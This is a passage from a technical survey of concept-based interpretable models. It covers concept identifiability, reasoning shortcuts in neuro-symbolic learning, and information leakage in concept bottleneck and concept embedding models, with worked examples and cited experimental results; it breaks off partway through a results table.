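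It would help to test this idea by giving people models with the same concept accuracy but different alignment, and checking whether people given the better-aligned models name the scores more reliably or predict them better on new images. Neither *GlanceNets* nor the 2023 paper includes such a study. The argument that alignment helps communication is persuasive, particularly for simple cases like scores A, B and C, but it doesn't establish how much a user gains when alignment improves by 8% or 15%. Until someone measures that gain, a DCI score is a proxy of the kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim advised validating with people first.

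Marconato and colleagues name the need for labels as the other major downside. Crowdworkers can supply them for hair colour but not for medical diagnosis. Labels from online sources or language models may leave out a concept the user needs, or combine several meanings of a word. Once a model is aligned, fitting names to its scores takes few examples. In a simplified case with $\ell$ independent yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching them to an unaligned representation could take up to $2^\ell$ examples, whereas an aligned one needs a number proportional to $\ell$, because changing each concept once is enough. For ten concepts, that means up to 1,024 examples compared with roughly ten. But the model must be aligned first, and for that GlanceNets need what their designers call a "moderate but non-trivial" number of labels.

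## What has to be given before a concept's meaning is fixed?

GlanceNets need concept labels for some of their training images. Labels are expensive, so it matters whether something cheaper could also fix a concept's meaning. That depends on identifiability: a concept is identifiable if the data and the designer's assumptions leave only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the concepts or changing their units. If two solutions fit equally well but give a concept different meanings, more data of the same kind cannot show which is right.

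### Images without labels

Suppose that a bird's shoulder patch varies in redness $r$ and size $s$, and that across all photographs these are independent standard Gaussian variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1). Concept whitening needs example images to rule out mixtures such as their normalised sum and difference,

$$u = \frac{r+s}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{r-s}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The joint density of $r$ and $s$ is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(r^2+s^2)/2}$. Since $u^2+v^2 = r^2+s^2$ and a rotation leaves areas unchanged, $u$ and $v$ have the same joint density. Therefore, no criterion that depends only on how the scores are distributed, such as correlation, can distinguish the two pairs.

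Reconstructing the image doesn't fix the concepts' meaning, because a decoder can recover $r$ and $s$ from $u$ and $v$ and draw the same bird. Task labels may not fix it either. If the class score is $3r + s$, a linear layer can compute it equally well as $2.83u + 1.41v$. But both $u$ and $v$ rise when the patch gets redder, so neither means "redness".

Gaussian variables are unusually easy to rotate, but the problem is general. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the following theorem. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more factors with a density of the form $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and

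$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

Every new variable depends on every original factor, but the new variables have the same distribution as the originals. A method that uses only images cannot identify which set of variables produced them. If its scores are disentangled with respect to one set, they are completely mixed with respect to the other.

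For example, suppose redness and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rotating them directly would turn the square of possible values into a diamond, which would reveal the rotation. To avoid this, one can transform each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and map the results back to the range from 0 to 1. A patch with redness and size both at 0.5 keeps those values. If its redness alone rises to 0.84, both new variables rise to about 0.76.

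The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous and independent, that the method uses no labels, and that the process producing the images could be anything. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues apply this impossibility proof to self-explaining networks. Those networks also learn from task labels, which the theorem excludes, but the class score above shows that task labels need not remove the ambiguity.

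Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets of simple images. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another data set.

### When structure in the data helps

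Learning concepts without labels may still be possible despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. As Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, a classical result shows that independent component analysis can recover independent factors, up to order and scale, if the factors are not Gaussian and the data are weighted sums of them. No comparable result holds in general when the mixing is non-linear.

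Sparse factors show why this works. Suppose redness and size are measured so that each is exactly zero in 90% of photographs, independently of the other. Their sum $u$ is zero only when both are zero, which happens in 81% of photographs. So $u$ is nonzero in 19% of photographs, as is the difference $v$, while redness is nonzero in only 10%. A method that searches for the sparsest description will therefore select the original factors over these mixtures.

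This gives sparse autoencoders a better justification than the theorem alone does, provided that concepts combine roughly linearly in the vectors the autoencoders decompose. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) cite evidence from many image and language models that human concepts are often encoded linearly. But independence is a strong assumption for real concepts, since red shoulders, for example, tend to occur with black bodies. Even when the factors are recovered, someone still has to find out what each one means. The method will also find the sparsest factors even if they are not the ones people have words for.

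### Task labels and a known rule

Task labels are more useful if the designer knows how they follow from the concepts. In a neuro-symbolic model, the designer writes this knowledge in advance as a logical rule, which turns a neural network's estimates of the concepts into a label. Even a correct rule may not force the concepts to have their intended meanings.

Suppose the rule accepts a bird if exactly one of two concepts holds, "red shoulder" or "hooked beak". A network that gets both concepts wrong on every photograph will still label every bird correctly. It mistakes a bird with neither property for one with both, but the rule rejects either kind. It mistakes a bird with only a red shoulder for one with only a hooked beak, but the rule accepts either kind.

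*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In one of its examples, a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

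They also show how to count shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true combination of concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule. The network's labels are right if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every combination $g$ that occurs in the data. Only one mapping $\alpha$ is the intended one, and all the others that meet this condition are shortcuts. If every combination occurs and the network can learn any mapping, it can replace each combination with any other that has the same label. The number of mappings that fit is then

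$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y},$$

where $n_y$ is the number of combinations with label $y$. For the two bird concepts this is $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$, so there are 15 shortcuts. With three concepts and a rule that accepts an odd number of them, it is $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$.

Extra requirements reduce the number. The counts below are for the two bird concepts and come from the paper's formulas or from listing the possibilities.

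| Requirement in addition to the rule | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Both concepts labelled for one combination | 8 |
| Different combinations must get different scores | 4 |
| Each score depends only on its own concept | 2 |
| Each score depends only on its own concept, and one combination is labelled | 1 |

A model that has to rebuild its images meets the third row's requirement, at least in theory, because it cannot rebuild two different birds from identical scores. The four remaining mappings are the correct one, one that reverses both concepts, one that swaps them, and one that swaps and reverses them. Disentanglement rules out the two mappings that swap the concepts. A single labelled bird then shows whether the concepts are reversed.

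The details of the rule also matter. With three concepts and one function that computes all three scores, the odd-number rule excludes the reversal without any concept labels. Under the reversal, a bird with none of the properties would appear to have all three, and the rule would wrongly accept it.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Marconato and colleagues tested whether trained networks learn shortcuts, using three neuro-symbolic methods. In one task, the networks saw two handwritten digits and learned from their sum, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. Of the models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, between 82.9% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. On the three-concept task, the share was 100% for every method. Making the models disentangled removed the shortcuts in both tasks. This makes sense for the sums, because a network that reads both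 digits in the same way must read two identical digits that add up to 8 as 4s.

Disentanglement was no longer enough when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The even pairs gave the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that classifies 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets all of these sums right and every digit wrong. Trained models behaved very similarly, with an F1 of 85% to 99% for the sums but below 1% for the digits.

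Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should have been enough to identify every digit. If the network reads a 4 correctly, the sum 4 + 6 fixes the 6, which fixes the 0. The sum 4 + 8 fixes the 8, which fixes the 2. The 9 fixes the odd digits in the same way. In practice, adding these labels left the digit F1 below 1% for two of the methods and raised it to only 21.5% for the third. Combining the labels with a penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits raised it to 88.0% and 98.6% for the first two methods, and to 41.5% for the third. So training can fail to find the right solution even when it is the only one that fits the sums and labels.

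A second task can also remove shortcuts. A network trained only on the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3 could read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. Models trained this way had a digit F1 of about zero. When they also had to predict the products of the same pairs, their F1 rose to between 98.3% and 99.8%. This improvement required no concept labels, but a designer needs a second task that depends on the same concepts and a correct rule for it.

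In a more realistic test, a model had to choose a car's actions from photographs of traffic, using 21 yes-or-no concepts and a set of safety rules. Without concept labels, its F1 was 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts. Adding concept labels lowered F1 for the actions to 68.2% but raised it for the concepts to 60.5%. A designer who looked only at how well the model chose actions would therefore have kept the version with less accurate concepts.

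### When the model also learns the rule

Concept bottleneck models usually have to learn the rule as well, since nobody writes down the weights of the final layer $f$. This makes many more shortcuts possible. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model decides whether the sum of two digits is odd. In a version with only a few different digits, it counts 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

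Their standard for success is also more lenient. The model may reorder the concepts or relabel each one's values, as long as the final layer undoes the change, because concepts learned without labels have no names. By this standard, the network that reverses the values of "red shoulder" and "hooked beak" has learned the right concepts, and a user only has to learn that 1 means "absent". By the 2023 definition, it has learned a shortcut, because the names were fixed in advance. The stricter definition seems more appropriate for a bottleneck model, because its users read the names and do not check for reversals.

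Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if there are no all-or-nothing shortcuts of the kind counted above, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. The proof assumes that the image determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability across combinations of concepts does not improve the final layer's predictions.

Their experiments support this. When the task was to predict the sum, which has no shortcuts if the model reads each digit separately, a bottleneck network without concept labels reached an F1 of 0.99 for the digits. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, its F1 for the digits was 0.09. A self-explaining network predicted whether the sum was odd almost perfectly, at 0.99, but its F1 for the digits was 0.49. Rebuilding the images and spreading the scores over more values, which help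 in theory, did not improve the digit predictions in this harder setting.

Another experiment shows that concept labels can leave open how a model should combine the concepts. The training pairs were odd-odd, even-even and odd-even, and the test pairs were even-odd. A model can fit the training data by recording 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtracting the second digit's value from the first's. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1) but a wrong answer, −1, for the test pairs. In the table, "rule labels" means that the final layer also learned directly from true concepts paired with the right answer.

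| Concept labels | Rule labels | F1 on kinds of pair seen in training | F1 on even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling every concept did not make the predictions reliable, because the labels constrain the scores but not how the final layer uses them. Only the model with both kinds of label did well on the new pairs. This matters for intervention because a user's corrections can produce a combination of concepts that was absent from the training data.

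### A few concept labels

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply when concept labels are available, because they give the factors' values directly. In the Gaussian example, if only the rotation of the axes is unknown, one photograph with known redness and size narrows the answer to a rotation or its mirror image. Real networks can mix factors in far more complicated ways, so they probably need more labels, perhaps many more.

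Fixing a concept's meaning seems to take surprisingly few labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained autoencoders without labels on four sets of simple images, including dSprites. They then used 100 or 1,000 labelled images to choose the most disentangled of 36 models. Two measures of disentanglement, one of them DCI, generally ranked the models well with 100 labelled images, about 0.01% of dSprites. Rounding the labels to five values or making a tenth of them random did little harm. Labelling only two of the factors worked somewhat less well, so they recommend labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

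Using the labels in training gave better results than using them only to choose a model. This is consistent with GlanceNets reaching strong alignment on dSprites with 1% of the images labelled.

None of this is a formal guarantee. Choosing the best of 36 models only works if one of them is already good, which depends on the images and on what autoencoders tend to learn. The four data sets also came from known factors that could vary independently, whereas the factors behind photographs of birds are not all known and cannot all vary independently.

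Fokkema and colleagues offer a guarantee, but only if a separate method has first recovered the underlying variables, up to their order and a transformation of each one. Labels are then needed only to match each variable to a concept name and to learn how to convert the variable into that concept, which is a much smaller task than learning the concepts from pixels. If the first step has mixed two variables, matching names to variables one by one cannot separate them.

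### Data sorted by concept

A designer may also be able to fix what concepts mean by collecting data in several ways. Rajendran and colleagues start with a general set of images and add sets filtered by a concept, such as images of dark red objects. The filtering can be noisy, and nobody has to label how red each image is.

They treat a concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space of vectors $z$, so that its value is $\langle a, z\rangle$, the length of $z$ along $a$ if $a$ has length 1. Let $p$ be the density of the general collection and $p_C$ that of a collection filtered to values near $b$. Then

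$$\log \frac{p_C(z)}{p(z)} = \log q\big(b - \langle a, z\rangle\big) + \text{constant},$$

where $q$ is the density of the filtering noise. The comparison depends on $z$ only through the concept's own value. In the Gaussian example, filtering for red shoulders would raise the average redness and leave the distribution of sizes alone. It would shift both $u$ and $v$, so the rotated axes would no longer fit as neatly as the originals.

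Rajendran and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call mild, $n$ concepts are identifiable from $n+2$ such collections. Ten concepts would need 12, however many other properties the images have. Earlier results generally required about as many collections as the hidden space has dimensions. The relation between the hidden vectors and the images can be almost arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is smooth and no two vectors give the same image.

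The theorem guarantees that each learned concept equals the true one up to a scale and a shift, in an unknown order. This is close to alignment, since a linear relation always rises or always falls, but the guarantee depends on how good the filtering is. If someone collected the "red shoulder" images by searching for marsh birds, the method would recover a mixture of shoulders and reeds. The researchers checked the theorem on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts.

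### Letting a person choose

If several sets of concepts fit the data, a designer could show them to an expert and ask which makes sense. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) produce the candidates in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* by sampling many models that could explain the labels, discarding the inaccurate ones, and picking a small set whose concepts differ as much as possible. The expert can also accept a single concept and ask for others that would complete it.

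One test of the method used artificial data with six clusters of points, for which seven valid sets of three concepts were known. Among 20 proposals, the best versions of the method found six of the seven sets, but three of the six versions found only one. Another test used hospital records, where the label was whether at least two of five vital signs had crossed a danger threshold. Without concept labels, all versions found four of the five concepts but missed blood pressure.

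These are easy cases, because each concept was a simple threshold on a few measurements. Three yes-or-no concepts already allow 65,536 mappings, so in a larger problem 20 proposals could easily leave out the right one. No experts took part, so the study doesn't show that people can recognise the right set.

### Does a given data set determine its concepts?

A data set does not determine its concepts if two ways of assigning them fit everything the designer has supplied but disagree on some possible image. One such pair is enough to show this, but proving that a data set does determine its concepts is harder because it requires ruling out every alternative assignment. For small problems, a computer can search for these alternatives. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces shortcuts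 to symmetries in the rule, such as two digits that can be swapped without changing any of the sums in the data.

But the count by Marconato and colleagues assumes that the concepts are independent of everything else in the image, which they call style. This assumption fails if reeds tend to appear with red shoulders and "reeds" is not on the list of concepts. A count of zero shortcuts would then not rule out a model that detects reeds instead of red shoulders. The count also assumes that the image determines the concepts, which is false when a bird's wing is hidden.

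The concept labels in CUB don't fix what the concepts mean, because two different networks could match all of them. The labels are set by majority vote within each species, so the 200 species have at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts. One network could match the labels by recognising the species and looking up its usual attributes. Another could examine each part of the bird, as long as it ignored individual variation and inferred any parts hidden in the image.

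A designer could distinguish between a concept's possible meanings using photographs on which those meanings disagree, labelled for the individual bird. These could show streaky brown female blackbirds, the few black terns with white underparts, or birds whose shoulders have been repainted in the image. To find more, the designer could train several models on the same data and label the images on which their concept scores differ most. If the models agreed everywhere, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, since they might all have learned the same shortcut.

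## Does a concept that predicts its label carry only that label's information?

Suppose four equally common bird species all have red shoulders, and a model's score for "red shoulder" is 0.6 for the first, 0.7 for the second, 0.8 for the third and 0.9 for the fourth. Every score rounds to "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept has the same value for all four species, so it carries no information about which of them is in the photograph. But the score carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, enough to identify the species every time.

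Even a linear final layer can use this code. Let $a_y$ be the score that the model gives to species $y$, and let the layer compute

$$s_y = k\,(2a_y z - a_y^2)$$

for some large number $k$. Apart from a term that is the same for every species, this equals $-k(z-a_y)^2$, so the species whose $a_y$ is closest to the score $z$ wins. With $k = 1000$ and a score of 0.7, the class scores are 480, 490, 480 and 450, and softmax gives the second species a probability above 99.9%. The weights on "red shoulder" are 1,200, 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. A user who read them would conclude that a red shoulder counts in favour of all four species, which sounds sensible, and would miss what the layer is doing.

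She might find out by intervening. Suppose she looks at a bird of the second species and confirms that its shoulder is red. The model has to replace 0.7 with a value that stands for "present". If that value is 1, the fourth species is the closest, so confirming a concept the model already had right makes the prediction wrong. Almudévar and colleagues point out that a concept bottleneck model has no principled value to insert here, because the concept alone does not determine the score.

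### Leakage about the task and about other concepts

In this example the extra information is about the task label, which makes it concept-task leakage. A score can also carry extra information about another concept, which is interconcept leakage. The score $Z_i$ leaks information about concept $j$ if

$$I(Z_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j).$$

The right-hand side allows for real correlations between concepts. A score for "black wing" should carry some information about "dark wing", because the true concepts are related. But if red shoulders and hooked beaks are unrelated, and the "red shoulder" score is slightly higher on birds with hooked beaks, the score leaks. A user who corrected the shoulder score would then also remove some of the model's information about the beak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) also use information-theoretic quantities to characterise leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability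 in Concept-based Models*.

The two kinds often occur together. A score that identifies the species also reveals every attribute that the species always has.

### Two concepts and eight unfamiliar digits

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 5, with a labelled concept for each. They then showed it the other eight digits and tried to sort these into odd and even using only the model's two concept scores. Both concepts are absent from all eight digits, so their true labels carry no information about whether a digit is odd. The scores still predicted this significantly better than guessing.

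Marconato and colleagues repeated the experiment with a linear classifier and measured leakage as

$$2\,\left|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12\right|,$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. A concept bottleneck model leaked about 28%, so it sorted about 64% of the digits correctly. This is less dramatic than it sounds, since 64% accuracy on two equally common groups takes only about 0.06 bits of information. But the right amount is zero.

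The network is trained with concept labels for 4s and 5s, but not for other digits such as 7s. Its scores on new digits presumably reflect how much each one resembles the digits it was trained on, and some resemble a 4 more than others do. Marconato and colleagues argue that extra labels for the 4s and 5s make this worse, because a score that tracks its concept more closely also conveys more about whatever is statistically tied to the concept. That seems too pessimistic for this case, because a score that was also correct on the new digits would be 0 for all of them and wouldn't distinguish between them. But labels for 4s and 5s don't train the network to score 7s correctly.

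In a second test, on dSprites, Marconato and colleagues trained models to recognise shape, size and rotation in images where position hardly varied. They then used images with shapes in many positions to test whether the scores for these three concepts could predict if a shape lay within a fixed distance of a certain point. The bottleneck model leaked 80%, which means that predictions made from its scores were correct nine times in ten.

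GlanceNets deal with this by rejecting unfamiliar images. An image is rejected if its scores lie far from those typical of every training class, or if the decoder reconstructs it poorly. Marconato and colleagues set these limits so that 95% of the training images passed. Without this step, a GlanceNet leaked about 30% on the digits and 98% on dSprites, more than the ordinary bottleneck model on both. With it, leakage fell to about 2% on the digits and a negligible amount on dSprites.

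So nearly all of the improvement comes from rejection, and on the digits the rejection rate alone explains most of it. The model rejected about 85% of the test digits and gave each a random label, which cannot leak anything. If the remaining 15% had leaked as much as before, the total would have been about 4.5%. The scores themselves seem to contain as much extra information as before. Rejecting a 7 instead of judging it by its resemblance to a 4 is sensible, but it cannot prevent leakage on images like those in the training data.

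### One concept that did the work of ten

The x-ray models of Margeloiu and colleagues leaked on familiar data. As described earlier, jointly trained models with a single concept predicted the arthritis grade much better than a predictor given the concept's true value. The full results also cover the other training schemes and a model with all ten concepts. The table gives the error in the predicted grade for three of the ten one-concept models and for the ten-concept model.

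| Source of the concept values | Concept 3 only | Concept 6 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The true value of concept 10 is one of the two least useful for predicting the grade. Yet the jointly trained model that used only this concept had the lowest error of all the one-concept models, and did almost as well as the model with ten. Its score for concept 10 evidently contained much of the information the network could extract from the x-ray.

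The sequential models beat the predictor with true values on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other. Results varied by less than 0.01 between training runs. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the independent and sequential models as similar to that predictor, which is roughly right but overlooks this difference. The sequential models' concept scores came from a network trained without arthritis grades. These models may have done better because a radiologist records the severity of a bone spur in whole steps, while the network can output 1.4, which may carry more information about the knee than either 1 or 2.

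With all ten concepts, the order reverses, and true values work far better than predicted ones. The models are then probably limited mainly by how accurately they predict the concepts from the image.

Leakage can also distort the explanation. On the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each concept mattered to a model's predictions with how much it mattered to a predictor trained on true concepts. The importances from the true-concept predictor accounted for 47% of the variation in the sequential model's importances, but only 24% of the variation in the joint model's.

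### Measuring what should not be there

The x-ray comparison suggests a general measure. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the model's surplus task accuracy over the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of model} - \text{accuracy of best predictor},\ 0).$$

For example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops. If the three are equally common and the only concept is "top", the best predictor is right a third of the time, so a model with 90% accuracy has a surplus of about 57 percentage points.

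A surplus is convincing evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that there is no leakage. The ten-concept x-ray models do worse than a predictor given the true concept values, so an equivalent measure based on error would be zero for them, even though joint training clearly produced leakage when there was only one concept. The measure also leaves out any extra information that the final layer doesn't use.

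Almudévar and colleagues instead look for the information directly. They leave some known properties off the concept list, train the model, and then try to recover those properties from its scores. If $N$ is a property left off the list, $C$ the true listed concepts and $Z$ the scores, they compute

$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)},$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The numerator is how much the scores reduce the uncertainty about $N$ for someone who already knows the true concepts. To estimate it, they train one small network to predict $N$ from $C$, and another to predict it from both $C$ and $Z$.

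On the robot-arm images of MPI3D, an ordinary concept bottleneck model's scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, which was not a listed concept. The figure was 18.5% on CIFAR-10 and only 3.8% on the CUB birds. The bird figure may be low because there was little extra information to leak, rather than because the model avoids leaking it. If every bird of a species has the same attribute labels and the listed attributes nearly identify the species, the true values of the listed concepts already reveal the unlisted ones.

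These measures require knowledge that designers may not have, such as labels for properties they left off the list. The oracle impurity score needs only the listed concepts. It is high when the model's scores are more closely related to one another than the true concepts are, so it mainly detects interconcept leakage. Almudévar and colleagues found that models with higher impurity scores also retained more unlisted information, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 across five data sets. Disentanglement, which DCI measures, was less consistently correlated with unlisted information. The correlation ranged in size from 0.43 to 0.99, so a good DCI score is weak evidence that a model doesn't leak.

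### Why do scores leak?

A yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit, but a soft score can carry more because it can take as many values as the computer can store.

Joint training can reward the model for using that capacity. In the example with four red-shouldered species, the concept loss would be lowest if every score were 1, but the final layer could not then tell the species apart, and its task loss would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Scores of 0.6 to 0.9 have an average concept loss of 0.30 and allow a task loss close to zero. The joint objective $L_Y + \lambda L_C$ is therefore lower for these leaking scores if $\lambda$ is below about 4.6. Raising $\lambda$ may only move the scores closer together. Scores of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 also identify the species, and their average concept loss is only 0.025, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 55 before scores of 1 gave a lower joint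 loss.

Leakage doesn't require joint training, though, as the sequential x-ray models suggest. Almudévar and colleagues also found that a model can keep information its task doesn't require. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of an object in a room, they trained a bottleneck model to predict the object's shape. Its scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was neither a listed concept nor relevant to the task.

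Unfamiliar data seem to be a setting in which leakage shows up, rather than its general cause. Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to a change in the data, where some property is nearly constant in training but varies at test time. This describes the digit experiment well, but the x-ray models leaked without any such change. Marconato and colleagues also say that leakage requires the property to be statistically related to the labelled concepts. Yet their own dSprites test produced more leakage than the digits did, although position in dSprites is unrelated to shape, size and rotation.

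Learned concepts are more likely to carry extra information when the concept set is incomplete. If the true concepts determined the label and the model predicted them perfectly, the final layer would gain nothing from extra information. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing concepts on CUB. The oracle impurity score of a jointly trained soft model was 4.69 with the full concept set, 12.97 without a random half of the concepts, and 16.29 without the half that best predicted the species.

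### Concept embedding models

Designers have sometimes given concepts more capacity on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022 to avoid the loss of task accuracy that a narrow bottleneck can cause. These models represent each concept with a vector, called an embedding, instead of a single number. For concept $j$, the network computes two vectors from the image, $v_j^+$ for "present" and $v_j^-$ for "absent", along with a probability $p_j$ that the concept is present. The final layer receives the mixture

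$$v_j = p_j\, v_j^{+} + (1-p_j)\, v_j^{-}.$$

A user intervenes by setting $p_j$ to 1 or 0. If she confirms that the shoulder is red, the final layer receives $v_j^+$ alone. But the network computed $v_j^+$ from this photograph, so the vector can still identify the species. The confirmation that ruined the prediction in the four-species example might therefore do no harm here. So a model that responds well to corrections may still have concept vectors that contain a lot of information unrelated to their concepts.

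Measurements generally find that concept embeddings carry more information beyond their labels than ordinary concept scores do. On MPI3D, embeddings removed 43.2% of the uncertainty about a property outside the concept list, compared with 28.1% for ordinary scores and 35.0% for a network trained without concept labels. Shapes3D was a partial exception. Embeddings there retained slightly less task-related information than ordinary scores, but about twice as much about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. In Galliamov and colleagues' experiments on birds, a version of concept embeddings trained to respond to interventions had an oracle impurity score of 8.74, the highest of the models they tested.

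Information can also be present without helping the model. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this with drawings of fictional robots, which they generated from a known rule. A robot's type depended partly on whether its feet were pointy or flat. The concept list named only the six specific kinds of foot in the training data, without the pointy/flat distinction, and 40% of the test robots had some other kind.

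The embeddings still encoded whether those unfamiliar feet were pointy or flat. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted this with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The model's final layer was also trained only on familiar feet, so it presumably had the same problem. Even after a simulated user had corrected every concept, the model was no more accurate than an ordinary network. A test of surplus accuracy could have found nothing wrong with this model.

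Similarly, a model can pass an intervention test because it hardly uses its concept values. When Skirzyński and colleagues used automatically generated concept lists, correcting the concepts changed the embedding model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points or less on average. They corrected concepts only where a change was likely to alter the prediction, which for this model was about 5% of the robots. The near-zero effect therefore did not mean that the embeddings contained only their concepts.

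### Rounding the scores

The most direct remedy is to remove the spare capacity by rounding each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposed this and called the result a hard concept bottleneck model. All four red-shouldered species then get a 1, so the concept's value no longer distinguishes them.

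A hard score that always matches the true concept cannot leak, because it is the true concept. It can leak only through its mistakes. If the score is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images, the extra information is at most

$$-\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits. This makes concept accuracy much more informative for hard scores than for soft ones. But small errors can add up over many concepts. The hard models that Galliamov and colleagues trained on birds had a concept accuracy of about 95.6%, which allows up to 0.26 bits per concept. Over 112 concepts that comes to 29 bits, when identifying one of 200 equally common species takes fewer than eight. Real mistakes are unlikely to form such an efficient code, but rounding doesn't rule it out.

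The accuracy lost to rounding depends on the concept list. In the experiments of Galliamov and colleagues, a jointly trained hard model identified 65.0% of bird species, compared with 70.8% for the soft version. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one after another so that each prediction can use the earlier ones, reached 76.1%. When the concepts carry little information about the task, however, rounding shows how much the soft model depended on leakage. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues had models predict the object's shape but left both the shape and the arm's position out of the concepts. The soft model was right 99.9% of the time and the autoregressive one 24.2%.

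Designers can also use rounding to test a finished model for leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's concept scores to present or absent. This didn't change which concepts the model predicted were present, yet on the automatically generated concept lists accuracy dropped about as much as when they inserted the true values. With one such list, inserting the true value for every concept lowered an ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that these models rely on leakage. With concepts chosen by hand, every type of model gained more from the true values than from its own rounded predictions.

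The test is easy to run because it needs no new labels. A drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the unrounded values, but not what it uses them for. They may contain a hidden code, or they may only reflect uncertainty. A score of 0.55 may mean that a shoulder is hard to see, and a final layer trained to give such scores less weight will do worse when they are rounded to 1.

### Penalising extra information

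Almudévar and colleagues keep soft scores and add the missing term to the training objective. Their minimal concept bottleneck model penalises

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information that score $j$ carries about the image once the true concept is known. For the four red-shouldered species this is two bits if the scores are 0.6 to 0.9, and zero if they are all equal.

Computing this quantity exactly is impractical, so they train the concept value to predict the score. They add random noise with a variance of 1 to each score and give it a fixed target, $m_j$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If $\ell_j(x)$ is the score before the noise, the penalty reduces to

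$$\tfrac12 \sum_j \big(\ell_j(x) - m_j\big)^2.$$

The usual concept loss allows two red-shouldered birds to have very different scores. This penalty pulls both towards 3. The noise matters because the scores will never match their targets exactly. If the four species had scores of 2.7, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3, then without noise, the final layer could still tell them apart. With the noise, these differences carry less than 0.04 bits of information.

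The table compares this model, at the strongest penalty, with the other models Almudévar and colleagues trained. The first three numeric columns show what share of the uncertainty about unlisted, task-related properties the scores remove, and the last three show task accuracy.

| Model | MPI3D, unlisted | CIFAR-10, unlisted | CUB, unlisted | MPI3D, task | CIFAR-10, task | CUB, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
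| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
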